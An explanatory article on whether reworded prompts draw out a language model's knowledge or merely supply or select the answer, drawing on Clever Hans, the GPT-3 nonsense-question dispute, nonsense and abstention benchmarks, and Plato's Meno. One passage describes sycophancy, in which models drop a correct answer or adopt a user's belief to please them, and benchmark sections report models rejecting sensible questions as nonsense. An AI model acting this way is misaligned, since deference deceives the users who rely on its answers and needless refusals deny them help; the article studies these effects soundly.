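# Prompt engineering and correct answers from language models: does the right prompt reveal knowledge or select the answer?

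## How a prompt shapes an answer, and why a correct answer is ambiguous

Prompt engineering means rewording or adding to a prompt to get better answers from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers: the user's question, any instructions from the chatbot's operator, and the conversation so far. Small changes to this text can change the answer. A user who gets a wrong answer will often rephrase the question or send a follow-up that challenges the answer, corrects it or asks again, and the next answer may be right.

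What happened in between is harder to say. The new wording may have drawn out something the model knew all along, which researchers call elicitation. It may have contained the answer, or a hint at it. Or the model's answers may vary from one try to the next, and the user stopped at a good one. The right answer looks the same in every case. ("Knew" is shorthand: a model knows an answer if training left it with information from which it can produce that answer without help from the questioner.)

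### From prompt to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of token n+1 given the n tokens before it. The software around the model then samples one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred rounds.

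A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. It raises every probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. At temperature 1, those probabilities don't change. The likelier token's probability rises to about 94% at 0.5 and falls to about 67% at 2. At 0, the software always picks the likelier token. Any single answer is therefore only one sample, and NYU's *Effect of Temperature*, a technical help page, recommends running a prompt repeatedly to see what is typical.

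Even temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer twice. Engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on an open model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the text gives the physicist's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds up numbers. A different order produces tiny rounding differences, which sometimes change which of two close candidates the model picks. When the engineers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts came out the same. Both birthplaces are true, so the difference doesn't matter here, but a user who preferred "New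 York City" would have got it about once in 125 tries without changing the prompt.

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pre-training, developers adjust the model to predict how existing documents, such as books, news articles, code and forum threads, continue. In post-training, they adjust it further on dialogues so that it follows instructions and gives helpful, accurate replies. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a modern chatbot as a character, "the Assistant", whose lines the model predicts much as it would predict those of a character in a story. On this account, post-training refines the character, but the model still works by prediction. The three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and are unsure how complete the account is. One fact in its favour is that a model fresh from pre-training already makes a rough assistant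 if the prompt is laid out as a dialogue, which one team did in 2021 with fourteen sample conversations.

Users of a chatbot usually see only part of the prompt. The operator can place a hidden preamble at the top that describes the character and perhaps shows how it talks. The conversation accumulates below that, and each new reply depends on all of it. If a user objects to an answer, both the answer and the objection become part of the prompt for the next answer.

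Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person tells the chatbot to think of an object, asks yes/no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its replies. If the person then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because no object was fixed at the start.

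### Four things a new wording can do

Suppose a user planning something for 2028 asks a model how many days it is from 20 February to 5 March. The model replies 13, which is right in most years, but 2028 is a leap year, so the correct answer is 14.

The user might now write, "How many days after 20 February 2028 is 5 March 2028?" This wording adds the year, which the old one left out, and makes clear that the first day doesn't count. It gives no hint of the answer, 14, beyond the information the question needs, so if the model now answers 14, the old wording was at fault.

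Another version adds the line "Write out each step before you give the total." The model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own output, so once it has written "9 days left in February", it can use that to work out the total. The line would suit any pair of dates and doesn't reveal the answer. Users now rarely need it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says developers cannot switch off the thinking these two models do before answering. Results that depended on asking older models for steps therefore need care when applied to newer ones.

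A third user writes, "I make it 14 days from 20 February to 5 March. Is that right?" The 14 is a cue, which is anything in a prompt that points to one particular answer beyond what is needed to state the question. A cue can also be subtle enough to sound like a fair reminder, such as "Don't forget about leap years." The model may well have the calendar rule stored, but the person who adds this reminder has usually seen the answer 13, knows why it is wrong, and has supplied the one step it missed.

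The last version begins "You are a payroll clerk counting days of leave." Clerks count the first day and the last, so 15 becomes the likely answer. The prompt has changed whom the model imitates, and a few words can be enough to do this. Marks and colleagues recount an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German, with no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German. The imitated person's standpoint can also determine which answer counts as right. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and which names France as champions, as a well-informed person would have in 2018. The intended reader matters too. A prompt that asks for an answer a five-year-old can follow may well produce "about two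 weeks".

One sentence can have several of these effects at once. The payroll line changes the character and also settles, in passing, how to count.

### What the user adds

Selection is choosing which prompt or answer to keep after seeing the outputs, a step that none of the four wordings includes. Someone with the answer key can ask a question in five ways, discard four replies and publish the fifth. The published prompt may contain no hint of the right answer, even though the person used the answer key to choose it.

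This makes statements about what models can do hard to interpret. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) takes "large language models can" to mean only that someone has found a prompted version that can, and "cannot" to mean that nobody has found one yet. This reading is fair for failures, and it mattered in the dispute over how OpenAI's GPT-3 replied to nonsense questions. It works less well for successes, because a model given the answer in its prompt also counts as a version that can, unless one adds a rule about what the person looking for the prompt was allowed to know.

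Repeating the prompt helps a little. Shanahan and colleagues argue that if a model is making something up, its answers to the same prompt will differ widely in meaning, whereas if it is drawing on stored information, true or false, they will be much the same each time. Consistency is therefore a sign that an answer has some basis, but that basis may be in the prompt. Including "I make it 14" in the prompt would make the replies as consistent as a stored fact would.

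Such cues are stronger because of sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want. The usual explanation is that post-training relies partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Even "Are you sure?" can act as a cue, since it suggests that the user doubts the answer. If the first answer was wrong, changing it looks the same whether the model found the mistake or merely deferred to the user.

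### The horse that could count

Psychologists met the same problem more than a century ago. In Berlin around 1904, a horse called Hans seemed to read, spell, do sums and tell the date, answering questions by tapping his hoof. A deliberate trick was unlikely, because his owner, a schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, believed in the horse's abilities, and strangers could get correct answers too.

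In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse while varying what the questioner knew. He showed Hans cards with numerals on them. When the questioner had seen the card, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests. When nobody present could see it, he was right in 8% of 49. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no human knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total. In the spelling test, Hans tapped out the position of each letter on a board. The questioner knew where only two letters stood, "a" and "s", and Hans got only those two right.

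He then varied whether the horse could see the questioner. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the tests in which he saw the questioner and in 6% of those in which he did not. In 39 of 108 earlier tests with smaller blinders, nobody could be certain whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he was right in 72% of those 39. Von Osten had counted them as tests without sight and wrongly concluded that the horse did not need to see anyone.

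The signal was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up very slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. Once Pfungst understood the signal, he could make Hans tap any number he liked. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results.

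The Clever Hans effect now refers to any right answer prompted by unintentional signals from a questioner who knows it. A questioner who does not know the answer cannot signal it by raising his head at the right tap, but everyone else in the room must be unaware of it too. In the calendar tests, Hans got 4 of 14 dates right, and his keeper, who was standing by, knew those four.

The same precaution works on language models. Users who do not know the answer cannot steer the wording towards it, and they cannot keep asking until it appears, because they cannot tell when it has. They may still lean towards a guess of their own, but a wrong guess will pull the model into error, and a later check against the answer key will reveal this. Models are easier to examine than Hans in one respect. Observers standing beside the horse missed the head movement, but a cue to a model is usually in the text,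 where anyone with the full prompt can read it. Discarded attempts, however, do not appear in a published conversation unless the user includes them.

### How much a right answer is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a right answer supports the claim that the model knows the answer. It is the chance of a right answer if the model knows, divided by the chance of a right answer if it does not. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model knows by this ratio gives the updated odds.

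Suppose the question is when a certain bridge opened, the true year is 1932, and a model that knows will always say so.

| Question | Chance of a right answer if the model knows | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the bridge open before 1950? | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| In which year of the twentieth century did it open? | 1 | 1/100 | 100 |
| The same, with "I'm fairly sure it was 1932" added | 1 | about 0.95 | about 1.05 |

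If a user starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model knows the answer, a correct answer to the yes/no question raises that chance to 67%. A correct answer to the open question raises it to 99%. When the prompt includes the hint, a correct answer raises it only to 51%.

The figure of 100 assumes that an ignorant model guesses evenly among a hundred years. Real guesses cluster, so the ratio is lower if 1932 is a common guess for bridges. It is also lower for open questions with fewer plausible answers. The number of days from 20 February to 5 March has perhaps three, so a correct answer is little better evidence of knowledge than a correct yes or no. Selection lowers the ratio even when the prompt stays the same. If the user knows the answer and keeps trying until 1932 comes up, an ignorant model will eventually produce it too.

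The same arithmetic applies to Hans. When the questioner knew the numeral, Hans was right 98% of the time, although he could not read. A horse that could read would have been right nearly every time, so the ratio was about 1 and Hans's right answers were no evidence that he could read. His score fell to 8% when nobody knew the numeral, so a right answer under those conditions would have favoured a reading horse by about 12 to 1.

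To calculate the ratio, users need to estimate how well a model without the relevant knowledge would have done, which they can seldom do. They can more easily do what Pfungst did with 3 and 4, and prompt the model for a different answer to see whether it gives one. They don't need to know the correct answer to run this test. A correct answer that follows a change of wording therefore raises the questions of whether the model had the knowledge and whether the user could have obtained the opposite answer as easily.

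## Public demonstrations: the dispute over nonsense questions

In July 2020 OpenAI was letting a limited number of people try GPT-3, a language model. It had no post-training, so anyone who wanted answers had to write a prompt that looked like the start of a document containing them. Over the next two years critics published absurd questions that GPT-3 answered as if they made sense, and defenders published prompts that led it to object to such questions. Most of them posted their prompts in full, so readers can see what each side added.

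### Lacker's questions and Cammarata's prompt

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, the software engineer Kevin Lacker (2020) tested how close GPT-3 came to passing for human. He used OpenAI's suggested question-and-answer prompt, which consisted of five ordinary questions with correct answers, such as who was president of the United States in 1955. GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes. When he asked questions nobody would normally ask, it answered that his foot has two eyes, that the sun has one, that jumping from Hawaii to seventeen takes two rainbows, and that there are three bonks in a quoit. It also answered yes when Lacker asked whether it understood these questions. He concluded that GPT-3 wasn't quite able to call a question nonsense.

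Some of the wrong answers contained real information. When asked who was president of the United States in 1600, GPT-3 answered Elizabeth I, and for 1620 it answered James I. Lacker thought these were good guesses, since both were rulers with some connection to the territory at about the right time. GPT-3 failed to reject the questions, but the prompt contained no example of a rejection. Lacker pointed this out himself and linked to a prompt that had some.

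Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, had posted that prompt on Twitter. Arram Sabeti's *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020) quotes his explanation that GPT-3 wasn't trying to be right, only to continue the text as the AI in it would. Cammarata therefore began the prompt with a short description of "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and added two nonsense questions as examples. GPT-3 then started to object to nonsense questions. Cammarata told Sabeti that he had not tried many prompts and might have been lucky.

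Sabeti put the quoit question to GPT-3 with Cammarata's prompt and looked at the probabilities. The most likely first token was "yo", at 36%, followed by "A" at 17.5%. When he typed the "A" himself, GPT-3 went on to write that a quoit has two bonks. He got the objection starting with "yo" because he was working at temperature 0, which always selects the most likely token. At temperature 1, the reply would have opened with "yo" only about 36% of the time.

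### Repairing the hard-drive answer

For a larger test, Sabeti wrote a prompt with Cammarata's description and thirteen example questions. Eight were sensible, such as one asking for the atomic number of gold, and five were nonsense, including two of Lacker's almost word for word. He then added new questions at the end, one at a time, and noted whether GPT-3 answered or objected. It objected to 14 of 15 nonsense questions. The one it missed asked how to calculate the volume of a square, which Sabeti suspected many people would miss too. It treated 29 of 36 sensible questions as sensible.

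GPT-3 needed help with one of those 29. It first answered "How does a computer hard drive work?" with "yo be real", an opening about twice as probable as any other. When Sabeti typed "A" in its place, GPT-3 explained that a hard drive uses a magnetic field to store data. He then noticed that only two examples in his prompt began with "How", and that both were nonsense, one about sporkling a morgle and the other about jumping to seventeen. He added two sensible examples with their answers, on changing a tyre and on how a radio works, and asked again. GPT-3 replied that a hard drive stores data on a spinning disk, and "yo" was no longer among the ten most likely openings. Sabeti reported 9 out of 10 for this group of questions, then 10 out of 10 with the better prompt. He used the 10 in his total, which would have been 28 on first attempts alone.

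The explanation of the hard drive came from GPT-3, which had produced one under the old prompt as soon as Sabeti supplied a single letter. The prompt therefore clearly elicited what GPT-3 already knew about the hard drive. The evidence that GPT-3 could tell sense from nonsense is weaker, because the label for the same question depended on the first word of a few examples.

The repair also depended on Sabeti knowing that the question made sense, which led him to look for a fault in the prompt. His test also included the ultraviolet catastrophe, a real problem in the history of physics. A user who had never heard of it could not have told whether GPT-3 was wrong to reject a question about it. Knowing the answers also affected where Sabeti looked for faults. If GPT-3 rejected a nonsense question only because it began with "How", he would count the result as a success and have no reason to reread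 the prompt.

New questions test a repaired prompt better than the question that led to the repair. GPT-3 then answered "How is paper made?" correctly, but it still rejected "How do you spackle a wall?", which resembles the question about the morgle. Sabeti wrote the spackle question to see whether GPT-3 was reacting only to the resemblance. He published these extra results but left them out of the 36.

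| Kind of sensible question | Example | Treated as sensible | In the total of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | How does a computer hard drive work? | 9 of 10 (10 after the repair) | Yes |
| Less common or more complicated | Why do humans need to sleep? | 8 of 10 | Yes |
| Physically impossible | Can I jump to the moon? | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Unknowable | What have I got in my pocket? | 5 of 10 | Yes |
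| Close to a nonsense question in the test | How many eyes does a chicken have? | 5 of 5 | No |
| Close to a nonsense example in the prompt | Where do people learn to play piano? | 2 of 8 | No |

If every row is included and only first attempts are counted, GPT-3 recognised 35 of 49 sensible questions, or 71%, compared with the 81% in Sabeti's conclusion. The fifth row is the best evidence in GPT-3's favour. It rejected a question about the eyes of a foot but answered the same question about a chicken, so it was using more than the form of the sentence. The last row is evidence against it. Sabeti asked where people learn to play piano, then "Where do I learn to play piano?", and GPT-3 objected to both. It answered "How do I learn to play piano?" with "Practice", and he stopped there. He published all three attempts, so readers can see how many he needed.

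### Hofstadter and Bender, and Davis's control

In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender made the critics' case again in *The Economist*, using a newer version of GPT-3. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. They also asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. Hofstadter saw in the replies a "mind-boggling hollowness" under a flashy surface. The Channel question was a weak example of nonsense, since a Sudanese refugee had walked nearly the whole length of the Channel Tunnel in 2015.

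The user "rictic" on the forum LessWrong replied with a transcript. In the prompt, rictic told GPT-3 to answer questions about things that had actually happened and to reply "yo be real" to nonsense. Before each question, rictic flipped a coin to decide whether it would be real or nonsense. GPT-3 sorted all nine questions correctly. Five were nonsense, including the one about Egypt. The transcript was rictic's first and only attempt, with the default settings. Random guessing would have a 1 in 512 chance of getting all nine right.

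That rules out luck, but it doesn't show what GPT-3 was sorting by. Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that it was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. The real questions in rictic's list were on ordinary topics, such as Barack Obama's height and the ingredients of a chocolate chip cookie, and the nonsense ones were all bizarre, so GPT-3 could have produced the same nine labels by sorting for either meaning or oddness. To tell these apart, Davis needed questions that were odd but meaningful. He also thought "yo be real" was a natural reply to a question nobody could be expected to answer, so he allowed "I don't know" as a third response and put an example of each kind in the prompt.

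GPT-3 called three of Davis's meaningful questions nonsense, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's licence and whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. It was right to say it did not know the name of the prophet Amos's mother, and right to object to the question about the name of Amos's pet lobster. Davis published every question he ran with this prompt. He judged GPT-3 better than chance at telling the three kinds of question apart but not reliable, and warned that the sample was very small. His results support the suspicion that GPT-3 was responding partly to how odd a question was, though its response to the lobster question suggests that oddness was not the only factor.

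Other people had similar trouble with rictic's prompt. One commenter on LessWrong asked who Warren Harding's great-grandparents were and got the reply "yo be real". Another reran the questions and blamed the sampling settings. At the default temperature of 0.7, a poor reply could come up by chance, then stay in the prompt and make further poor replies likely. The commenter had the software draw 20 replies to each question and keep the most probable one. GPT-3 had earlier objected to a question about the size of the house where the nineteenth-century writer Lysander Spooner grew up. Now it replied that there was no record, which seems to be right.

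This defence is partly fair, because keeping the most probable reply requires no answer key, so a user who doesn't know the answer could do the same. But the commenter chose the setting after seeing the failures, and it did not always help. Under that setting, GPT-3 gave wrong names for Harding's great-grandparents and rejected a question about fitting ten elephants into a Tesla, which it had earlier correctly answered "no". Random sampling also cannot explain Sabeti's false alarms, since he worked at temperature 0.

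### How much the warning was worth

All the "yo be real" prompts warned GPT-3 that nonsense questions were coming. A third LessWrong commenter argued that this warning explained most of the prompts' effect. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary writing, so a model should start by assigning a very low probability to any given question being nonsense. Someone who knows what countries and bridges are will find the question about Egypt absurd enough to outweigh that low starting probability, but someone who doesn't will assume the question has an answer, as a student does in a hard exam on an unfamiliar subject.

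The commenter used rough guesses to illustrate this. Suppose a question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense without a warning and a 1 in 3 chance with one. Suppose also that the model objects once the chance reaches 80%. The calculation is easier in odds, which are the chance that the question is nonsense divided by the chance that it isn't.

| Stage | Chance of nonsense | Odds | Factor needed to reach 4 to 1 |
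|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | about 40,000 |
| After the warning | 1 in 3 | 1 to 2 | 8 |
| Point at which the model objects | 80% | 4 to 1 | none |

The warning raises the odds from 1:9,999 to 1:2, a factor, or likelihood ratio, of about 5,000. The wording of the question then has to supply only the remaining factor of 8. Without the warning, it would have to supply the full 40,000.

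Three independent clues that each double the odds give a factor of 8. A program with no understanding of the subject could easily collect three by looking for words that seldom occur together, such as "Obama" and "prime number". A factor of 40,000 would take more than fifteen such clues.

The difference also shows in false alarms. A crude rule that rejects every nonsense question and one sensible question in eight would have a factor of exactly 8. It would be right about 94% of the time on a test that is half nonsense. Among 10,000 ordinary questions that include one nonsense question, it would reject that one and about 1,250 sensible ones.

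By Sabeti's totals, GPT-3 objected to 93% of nonsense questions and 19% of sensible ones, so an objection multiplied the odds that a question was nonsense by 4.8. Leaving out the unknowable questions, as he suggested, raises the factor to about 12. Both figures are close to the commenter's 8. The test could not have shown a factor of 40,000, because that would take tens of thousands of sensible questions with almost no false alarms.

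The starting figure is a guess, but the argument doesn't depend much on it. If 1 question in 100 were nonsense, the warning would supply a factor of about 50 instead of 5,000, and the question would still need to supply a factor of only 8.

Cammarata had a more serious objection, that GPT-3 may not have been judging the questions at all. Lacker's prompt showed five questions with straight answers, and in such a document the next reply is very likely to be another straight answer, however silly the question. On this view, the warning worked more as permission to object than as evidence about the question. The commenter was not persuaded, because predicting what people write includes predicting when they would call a question nonsense. One way to test Cammarata's view would be to permit objections in the prompt but add that only one question in a thousand will need one. If GPT-3 lacked only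 permission, it should still object to nearly as much nonsense as before. No one in the dispute tried such a prompt.

### Nonsense without a warning

By the end of 2022, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and a LessWrong user reported that it handled a set of these questions with no special prompt. *BullshitBench v2* (Peter Gostev, 2026) now tests models on 100 harder nonsense questions that sound professional, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. Gostev builds them in 13 ways, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it cannot work. One, which AI Productivity quotes in *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, asks how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings is due to the font weight of its invoices and how much to the colours of its financial dashboards. The questions come with no warning that any might be nonsense.

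Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade every reply. A reply gets 2 points for clearly rejecting the premise, 1 for raising problems but going along with it, and 0 for treating the question as valid. Its final score is the average of the three grades. The most recent results in Gostev's repository, from 7 May 2026, are for the chat version of GPT-5.5. It clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. On an older set of 55 general questions, it clearly rejected 8, partly challenged 20 and accepted 27.

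Arena, a site that compares models, reports that in an earlier round with 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the rate of clearly rejecting nonsense questions ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached 48%. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have known only half as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 about invoices and fonts. Arena attributes the gap to training, because neither model size nor extra reasoning explains it.

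In terms of the odds calculation, training could have done this either by making a model better at recognising what is wrong with a question or by making it more likely to assume from the start that a question is nonsense, as if the warning were built in. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations, because all 100 questions are nonsense and a model that rejected everything would get full marks. Sabeti, rictic and Davis all included sensible questions. Adding odd but meaningful questions in the style of Davis, from the same five fields, would show how many false alarms accompany a score of 91%.

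A low score is ambiguous too. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, an independent analysis of 8,000 published replies, points out that the grading instructions give 0 to a model that notices the nonsense, reads it as a metaphor and then helps anyway. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, but proposed a definition and built a scoring scheme on it. All three judges gave it 0. Of the 3,242 replies graded as accepting nonsense, 194 (6%) contained explicit wording of this kind, though the figure is approximate because it comes from a search for set phrases. The low grade is fair from the standpoint of a user who acts on the reply, since the scoring scheme is useless either way, but it is misleading as evidence about what the model recognised.

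The judges also disagree fairly often. Arena reports agreement of roughly 80%, while the critique reports a split verdict on 30% of replies and finds that GPT-5.2 graded OpenAI's models about a quarter of a point higher than the other two judges did. These inconsistencies are far too small to explain a spread from 2% to 91%, but because of them, small differences between neighbouring models mean little.

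The critique reports 25 comparisons of the same model at different reasoning levels. More reasoning before the answer raised the score in 8, lowered it in 11 and made no clear difference in 6. The grading may explain part of the loss, because reasoning made many models write longer replies in which the help outweighed the objection. But *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in 20 models tested on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively, including some with false premises or unknown answers. Training models to reason lowered the rate at which they declined by 24% on average.

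Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a carefully written system prompt (an operator's hidden instructions). It made models decline more often, much as Cammarata's description did for GPT-3, but in the researchers' view it did not fix the underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. An operator who mainly wants fewer confident answers to bad questions can still use such a prompt, provided someone also checks how many good questions the model declines.

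### What one demonstration can establish

The people in the 2022 argument had seen largely the same transcripts. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Scott Aaronson (2022) describes an email exchange in which Pinker, Davis, Hofstadter and the psychologist Gary Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Hofstadter later changed his mind about the field, saying in an interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* that the accelerating progress had caught him completely off guard.

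A single transcript can refute a claim that something never happens, so Cammarata's prompt was enough to show that GPT-3 could produce an objection to nonsense. Lacker's questions showed that it did not do so dependably. The two results are compatible because they come from different prompts. Defenders of GPT-3 argued that failures prove very little. Sabeti wrote in *GPT-3* (2020) that a failed task "only proves that your prompt didn't work". But a wrong answer can still mislead someone who uses the default prompt.

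Even a careful demonstration is weak evidence of how often a model succeeds or fails. A model that sorted only 72% of such questions correctly would still get nine out of nine about one time in twenty. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time. The best score in December 2026 was 92.4%. A critic who tries enough easy questions can therefore still find one that a leading model gets wrong, though a defender can usually get a correct answer by asking again.

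Selection can also happen without anyone cherry-picking. Suppose a model recognises nonsense half the time, and 20 people each try three nonsense questions once. Each person has a 1 in 8 chance of seeing three correct objections, so there is a 93% chance that at least one of them does. If only those people post their results, readers will overestimate the model, even though each transcript is an honest, unedited first attempt. Embarrassing failures can mislead readers in the same way. It helps if people commit to publishing their results before they see them, but publishing the full prompt doesn't address this problem.

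A follow-up question is often more informative than another correct answer. Davis asked GPT-3 whether a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, and it correctly answered yes, almost two years ahead. He then asked about 7 April, and it also answered yes, which was wrong.

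## Arguments and mathematics: what a correct answer can prove

GPT-3's defenders in the dispute over nonsense questions relied on a general argument that one of the model's early testers had made in 2020: sampling can prove that a model knows something but not that it doesn't. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had similarly said that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. The tester compared GPT-3 to a child taking an intelligence test. A child who dislikes the examiner can easily fail on purpose, but hardly anyone gets a high score by accident. A wrong answer may therefore be due to a poor prompt or an unlucky sample, and the tester concluded that what matters is whether any prompt works.

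A correct answer proves little if the prompt contained it or the user picked it from many answers. But if people can blame every failure on the prompt, nobody can show that a model lacks an answer.

### How much the user contributes

Some results fit the maxim well. One user measured how often GPT-3 could sort a list of five whole numbers. It succeeded 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in ordinary English, 50% when it gave ten worked examples, and 76% when it looked like documentation for Python code and gave no examples. Blind guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time, because five different numbers have 120 possible orders. The documentation layout gave no hint of the right order for any list, so the order must have come from GPT-3.

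Other correct answers are not evidence that the model can solve the problem. Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct because the prompt contained it. If the prompt instead tells the model to answer with a random number between 50 and 60, 57 will come up about once in eleven tries, so a user who runs the prompt ten times has a 61% chance of seeing it at least once.

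Information theory can measure how much of a correct answer came from the user. Picking out one of N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits of information, so naming the right year in a century takes about 6.6 bits. A user with the answer key who keeps one of 20 replies can contribute up to 4.3 bits by that choice. With 100 replies to choose from, the user can contribute all 6.6, and the model need not have known anything. But if someone asks a one-line question and keeps the best of 20 replies, those 4.3 bits are a tiny part of the information in a correct proof several pages long. The model must have supplied nearly all of the proof, whether it worked the proof out or had stored it.

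The number of discarded replies is therefore part of the result. The tester behind the maxim made a rough count of this kind for poetry. With GPT-2, the previous model, he read 50 to 100 poems for each one he kept, or about six bits of selection. With GPT-3, he read three to five, or about two bits.

### Failures and the search for a better prompt

If "the model knows the answer" means only that some prompt produces it, no number of failed prompts can refute the claim, because an untried prompt might work and there are too many to try them all. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁸ different prompts of exactly ten tokens.

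The claim becomes testable once researchers say in advance which prompts count and what the people writing them may know. Suppose they collect many rewordings from people without the answer key, draw 60 at random, and find that none gets the right answer. If 5% of the collection worked, the chance of 60 failures would be less than 5%. The researchers can conclude that few ordinary wordings produce the answer. The model may still have the answer stored, but a user without the answer key is unlikely to get the model to give it.

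The tester asked critics to try several prompts and settings before declaring that GPT-3 could not do something. That is reasonable, and people who declare that GPT-3 can do something should do the same and report the prompts that failed.

The maxim also leaves open what "knows" means. A commenter on LessWrong asked what to make of a model that explains gravity with general relativity in 10% of its replies, uses Newton's theory in 20%, and is irrelevant in the other 70%. Sampling alone cannot show whether such a model understands gravity.

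### Socrates and the slave boy

Plato's *Meno*, written in the early fourth century BC, contains a case of the same problem. Socrates wants to show that people already have knowledge in them and only need reminding. He draws a square with two-foot sides for a slave boy who has never studied geometry, and asks how long the sides would be if the area were doubled to eight square feet. The boy says four feet, but finds by counting that this gives sixteen square feet. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he doesn't know.

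Socrates now puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. He asks whether each diagonal cuts its square in half. The boy agrees and counts four halves inside the tilted square. He works out that it covers eight square feet, so the side he was looking for is the diagonal of the original square.

Socrates drew the diagonal, which is the answer, though he says that he taught the boy nothing and only asked questions. Most of the boy's replies from then on were a yes or a small number. The boy still contributed something, since he could check the area by counting, which had exposed his two earlier mistakes, and so recognise a right answer that he had not been able to find. Socrates could have tested this by leading him just as confidently to a wrong line, much as Pfungst got Hans to tap 14 for 3 + 4. If the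 boy had agreed to that too, his agreement about the diagonal would have meant little.

Socrates compares the boy's new opinions to a dream and does not yet call them knowledge. He says the boy will come to know the matter as well as anyone if people ask him about it many times and in many ways. Later in the dialogue he adds that true opinions tend to run away until the person who holds them ties them down by working out the reason for them.

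### Four accounts of one answer

Modern philosophers also deny that a lucky guess is knowledge, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes Bertrand Russell, Keith Lehrer and Marshall Swain saying so. They disagree about what else knowledge requires, and the differences matter for prompted answers. Suppose the user in the earlier example knows that the bridge opened in 1932. The model first answers 1930. The user tries other wordings, and the fourth, which begins "You are a historian of engineering" and contains no date, gets 1932.

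On the simplest account, the model knows the date if training stored it and some prompt can retrieve it. Much research has relied on something like this. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes tests that ask a model to complete sentences such as "The capital of Germany is". The fact counts as known if one wording succeeds, even though a model that completes one sentence with Berlin may complete a paraphrase with Hamburg. By this standard, the model knows the date if the historian prompt produces it. The same is true of a prompt that includes "I'm fairly sure it was 1932", unless the account excludes prompts that contain the answer. Excluding them still leaves the problem of selection, because a model guessing evenly among ten years would hit the right one at least once in four independent tries 34% of the time.

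A stricter account treats knowing as a reliable capability. Two philosophers who developed it for machine learning imagine a man named Kevin who correctly separates genuine Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorised the labels of these particular vases, or he may be sorting them by condition, which works here because the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Either way, he may do badly on vases he has never seen. They propose that a model can do a task if, under some conditions, including a prompt, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task.

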